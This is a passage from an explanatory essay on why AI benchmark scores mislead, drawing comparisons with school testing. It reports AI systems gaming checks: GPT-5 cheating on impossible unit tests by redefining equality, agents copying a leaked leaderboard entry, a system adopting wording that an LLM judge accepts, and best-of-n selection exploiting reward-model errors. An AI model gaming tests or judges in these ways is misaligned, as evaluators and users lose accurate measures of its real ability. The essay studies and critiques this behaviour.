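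They also found that some benchmarks had no questions across wide ranges of difficulty. A model can improve a lot within such a range without its score changing. Where many questions have about the same difficulty, a small improvement can add many points. That gives developers a reason to concentrate on that level of difficulty, as Chicago's teachers apparently did on pupils near the pass mark.

A second kind of missing case is a model version that a company tested but never released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) described this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Companies could test several versions privately and release the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before launching its Llama 4 models.

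Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves their scores up or down, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will then be about 20 points too high, on average. A company that tested only one version would get no such advantage.

The leaderboard's operators replied that versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the best scorer is also picking a better model. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Differences in quality can explain most of the best version's lead. If real quality has an SD of 30 points and chance still has an SD of 10, the best of 27 versions will score about 63 points above average, and only about 6 of those points will be due to luck.

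Fresh votes after release would remove even those 6 points, if the operators discard the votes from private testing. But a company that tests many versions would still have an advantage, because it can find the one whose style voters like best, and voters may prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a more accurate one. So it is still worth asking how many versions a company tried.

### Check for cheating and faulty marking

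METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Suppose a model tries a task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Because the time horizon depends on a success rate of 50 per cent, this task is too long for the model by the first method and within its range by the other two. Anyone comparing two models' horizons has to know that the testers treated cheating the same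 way for both.

Programming benchmarks usually check a model's code by running unit tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with the right result. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes how Zhong and colleagues wrote tests that no program could pass without cheating. One required a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5, a 2025 model, cheated in 76 per cent of cases, the highest rate they found. One trick was to redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

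Passing one of these impossible tests is more conclusive evidence of cheating than the erasure counts used in schools, because a class may have many erasures for innocent reasons. But the 76 per cent doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheated on ordinary problems, where it could often succeed by writing correct code.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a related check for leaked answers. The tester includes a few cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives the same wrong answer may have seen the answer key. Wahi treats a match as a reason to investigate rather than proof, since it could also be a coincidence or a fault in the marking.

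Agents can also copy each other. During Smith's experiments, a data leak let two agents read the study's leaderboard and submit identical copies of another agent's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period before analysing the results. That probably discarded some honest work, but it was safer than guessing which other agents had read the leaderboard.

OpenAI found faulty tests when it audited coding benchmarks in 2026. If 10 of 100 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90. A score above 90 is a reason for suspicion, since a model that scores 95, for example, must have passed at least five of the faulty tests, perhaps because it saw the expected solutions in training.

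Some developers use one language model to judge another's work, which creates a new way to raise a score. Wahi describes a system that had to find defects and explain its reasons. After an automatic change to the system's instructions, the judge accepted 80.0 per cent of its explanations, up from 23.1 per cent. The system had adopted wording that the judge was more likely to accept. Its precision, the share of reported defects that were real, had not changed. This was one incident in one system, but it is a clear example of score inflation, which the developers could recognise because they had also measured precision.

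### When the best of many candidates is worse

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. According to Wahi's summary, Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that too much of this training can make a model produce answers that the reward model scores more and more highly while an independent measure of their quality declines.

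Wahi built a model small enough to work out exactly. A system can produce only five answers. Each has a probability, a true value and a proxy score:

| Answer | Probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common answers but badly wrong about the two rare ones. Suppose the developer lets the system answer n times and keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. Let F be the probability that a single attempt scores no higher than a given answer, and G the probability that it scores lower. The developer keeps that answer with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, since all n attempts must score no higher than it and at least one must match it.

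For answer c and eight attempts, F is 0.96 and G is 0.80, which gives 0.72 − 0.17 = 0.55. The same calculation for every answer gives these averages:

| Attempts | Chance of keeping c, the best answer | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight attempts, the developer gets better answers by choosing the one with the highest proxy score. With 64 attempts, the system has usually produced at least one d or e, and these get the highest proxy scores. With 1,000, the developer almost always ends up with e, which is much worse than the average answer from a single attempt.

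An ordinary audit, comparing the proxy with the true value on randomly drawn answers, would have given little warning. The correlation would be 0.93, because only one answer in 25 is a d or an e and these answers hardly affect it.

Training the system gives a similar pattern, but the true value falls more gently. When Wahi gradually shifted the probabilities of the five answers towards those with high proxy scores, the true value rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested.

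The result depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. Wahi also tried a proxy that gives 0.90 to answer a, which is common and worthless. With that proxy, the true value falls from the start, to 0.18 with two attempts. An audit would easily have revealed the problem, because the proxy's correlation with the true value is about −0.43 among ordinary answers. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, the best answer still scores highest, however many attempts there are.

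Wahi chose the numbers in the five-answer model, so it shows only what can happen. Smith's experiments with real programs give some evidence that it does happen. The agents wrote programs to find DNA patterns and received a score from a quick test on 15 artificial proteins. Smith then ran the finished programs on a fuller test with 53 real proteins, which the agents had not used.

Agents wrote some of the programs in a single attempt, with no chance to revise. One group of 114 agents had received long instructions about following the scientific method, and another group of 83 had received shorter ones. Smith repeatedly drew a number of programs at random from each group and kept the one with the best quick score.

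As more programs were drawn, the chosen program's full score fell in the first group, but rose and then levelled off in the second. The first group contained a program with the top quick score but a poor full score, and a larger draw was more likely to include it, in which case it was chosen. The second group had no such program. The contrast therefore depends largely on one program out of 114, and a new set of attempts might have reversed it.

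Revising a program over many rounds could also lower its full score. In one run, the full score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept raising the quick score. In another, the full score was still rising midway through the run, from 0.859 to 0.874. Smith also tried existing systems that improve programs by mutation and selection. Their final programs had almost perfect quick scores but either scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the full test or found no patterns. The best full score in the study, 0.882, came from a run whose quick score never rose above 0.84.

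The quick score was usually a reasonable guide to the full score. Among single attempts, the two rose and fell together up to a quick score of about 0.87, but not above that. Agents given the shortest instructions had the best quick scores, averaging 0.89, and agents given the full scientific method had the worst, averaging 0.80. On the full test, the best programs from the two groups nearly tied, at 0.874 and 0.877.

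Smith studied one problem with one language model, so the figure of 0.87 does not apply to other benchmarks. The practical lesson is to retest the winner along with a few systems ranked just below it. If those systems beat the winner on the second test, the top of the ranking is probably no longer informative.

### Where the comparison with schools and hospitals fails

With AI systems, unlike children or patients, testers can copy a model, train one copy for a test and leave the other untouched, or run the same question a hundred times. A child who has practised for an examination can't go back to being unprepared, so nobody can give Ash and Cedar identical preparation from the same starting point. Phelps's objection that pupils may stop trying when a test doesn't count is also less of a worry, because a tester can give a model the same instructions each time.

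That advantage depends on being able to retrain the models, and Wang and Heckel used ones that anyone could download and retrain. If a company offers its model only through a website, outsiders can ask it new questions but may be unable to retrain it as they do its rivals. They then have to rely on the company's account of what the training included.

The people and systems under pressure also respond differently. A teacher usually sets the priorities, does the preparation and gives the lessons, and most teachers care whether children learn. In AI, the developer and the model have separate roles. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* argues that companies treat benchmarks as marketing, since a good score raises a company's valuation and later doubts from academics don't lower it. The training process reinforces anything that raises the score, even if a person would call it cheating. Programmers at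 an ordinary software company, by contrast, don't want to disable their own tests, because they need them to find faults before customers do.

So a remedy that works on companies may not work on models. Larger penalties for misleading advertising might restrain a company, but they would not stop a model from finding a fault in a test during training. Better tests would help with that, but the company could still publish only the results it liked.

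The largest difference is that an AI developer can try far more options than a school can. A school can try perhaps one new timetable a year, and parents and inspectors would notice if lessons became absurd. A developer can generate thousands of answers or programs in a day and keep the highest scorer. In Wahi's example, the comparison is between eight attempts and 1,000. With that many attempts, errors too rare to matter in a school can determine which answer an AI system gives.

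Developers can limit the pressure in ways that a ministry can't. They can restrict how far training moves a model from its starting point, or stop when a separate measure begins to fall. Wahi points out that a limit on distance alone is not enough, because a model needs to change only slightly to exploit an error in how the proxy scores a common answer. Stopping in time requires a measure of quality that the training doesn't use. If developers keep using that measure to decide when to stop, it gradually becomes a target too, so the final check needs questions that weren't used in any earlier decision.
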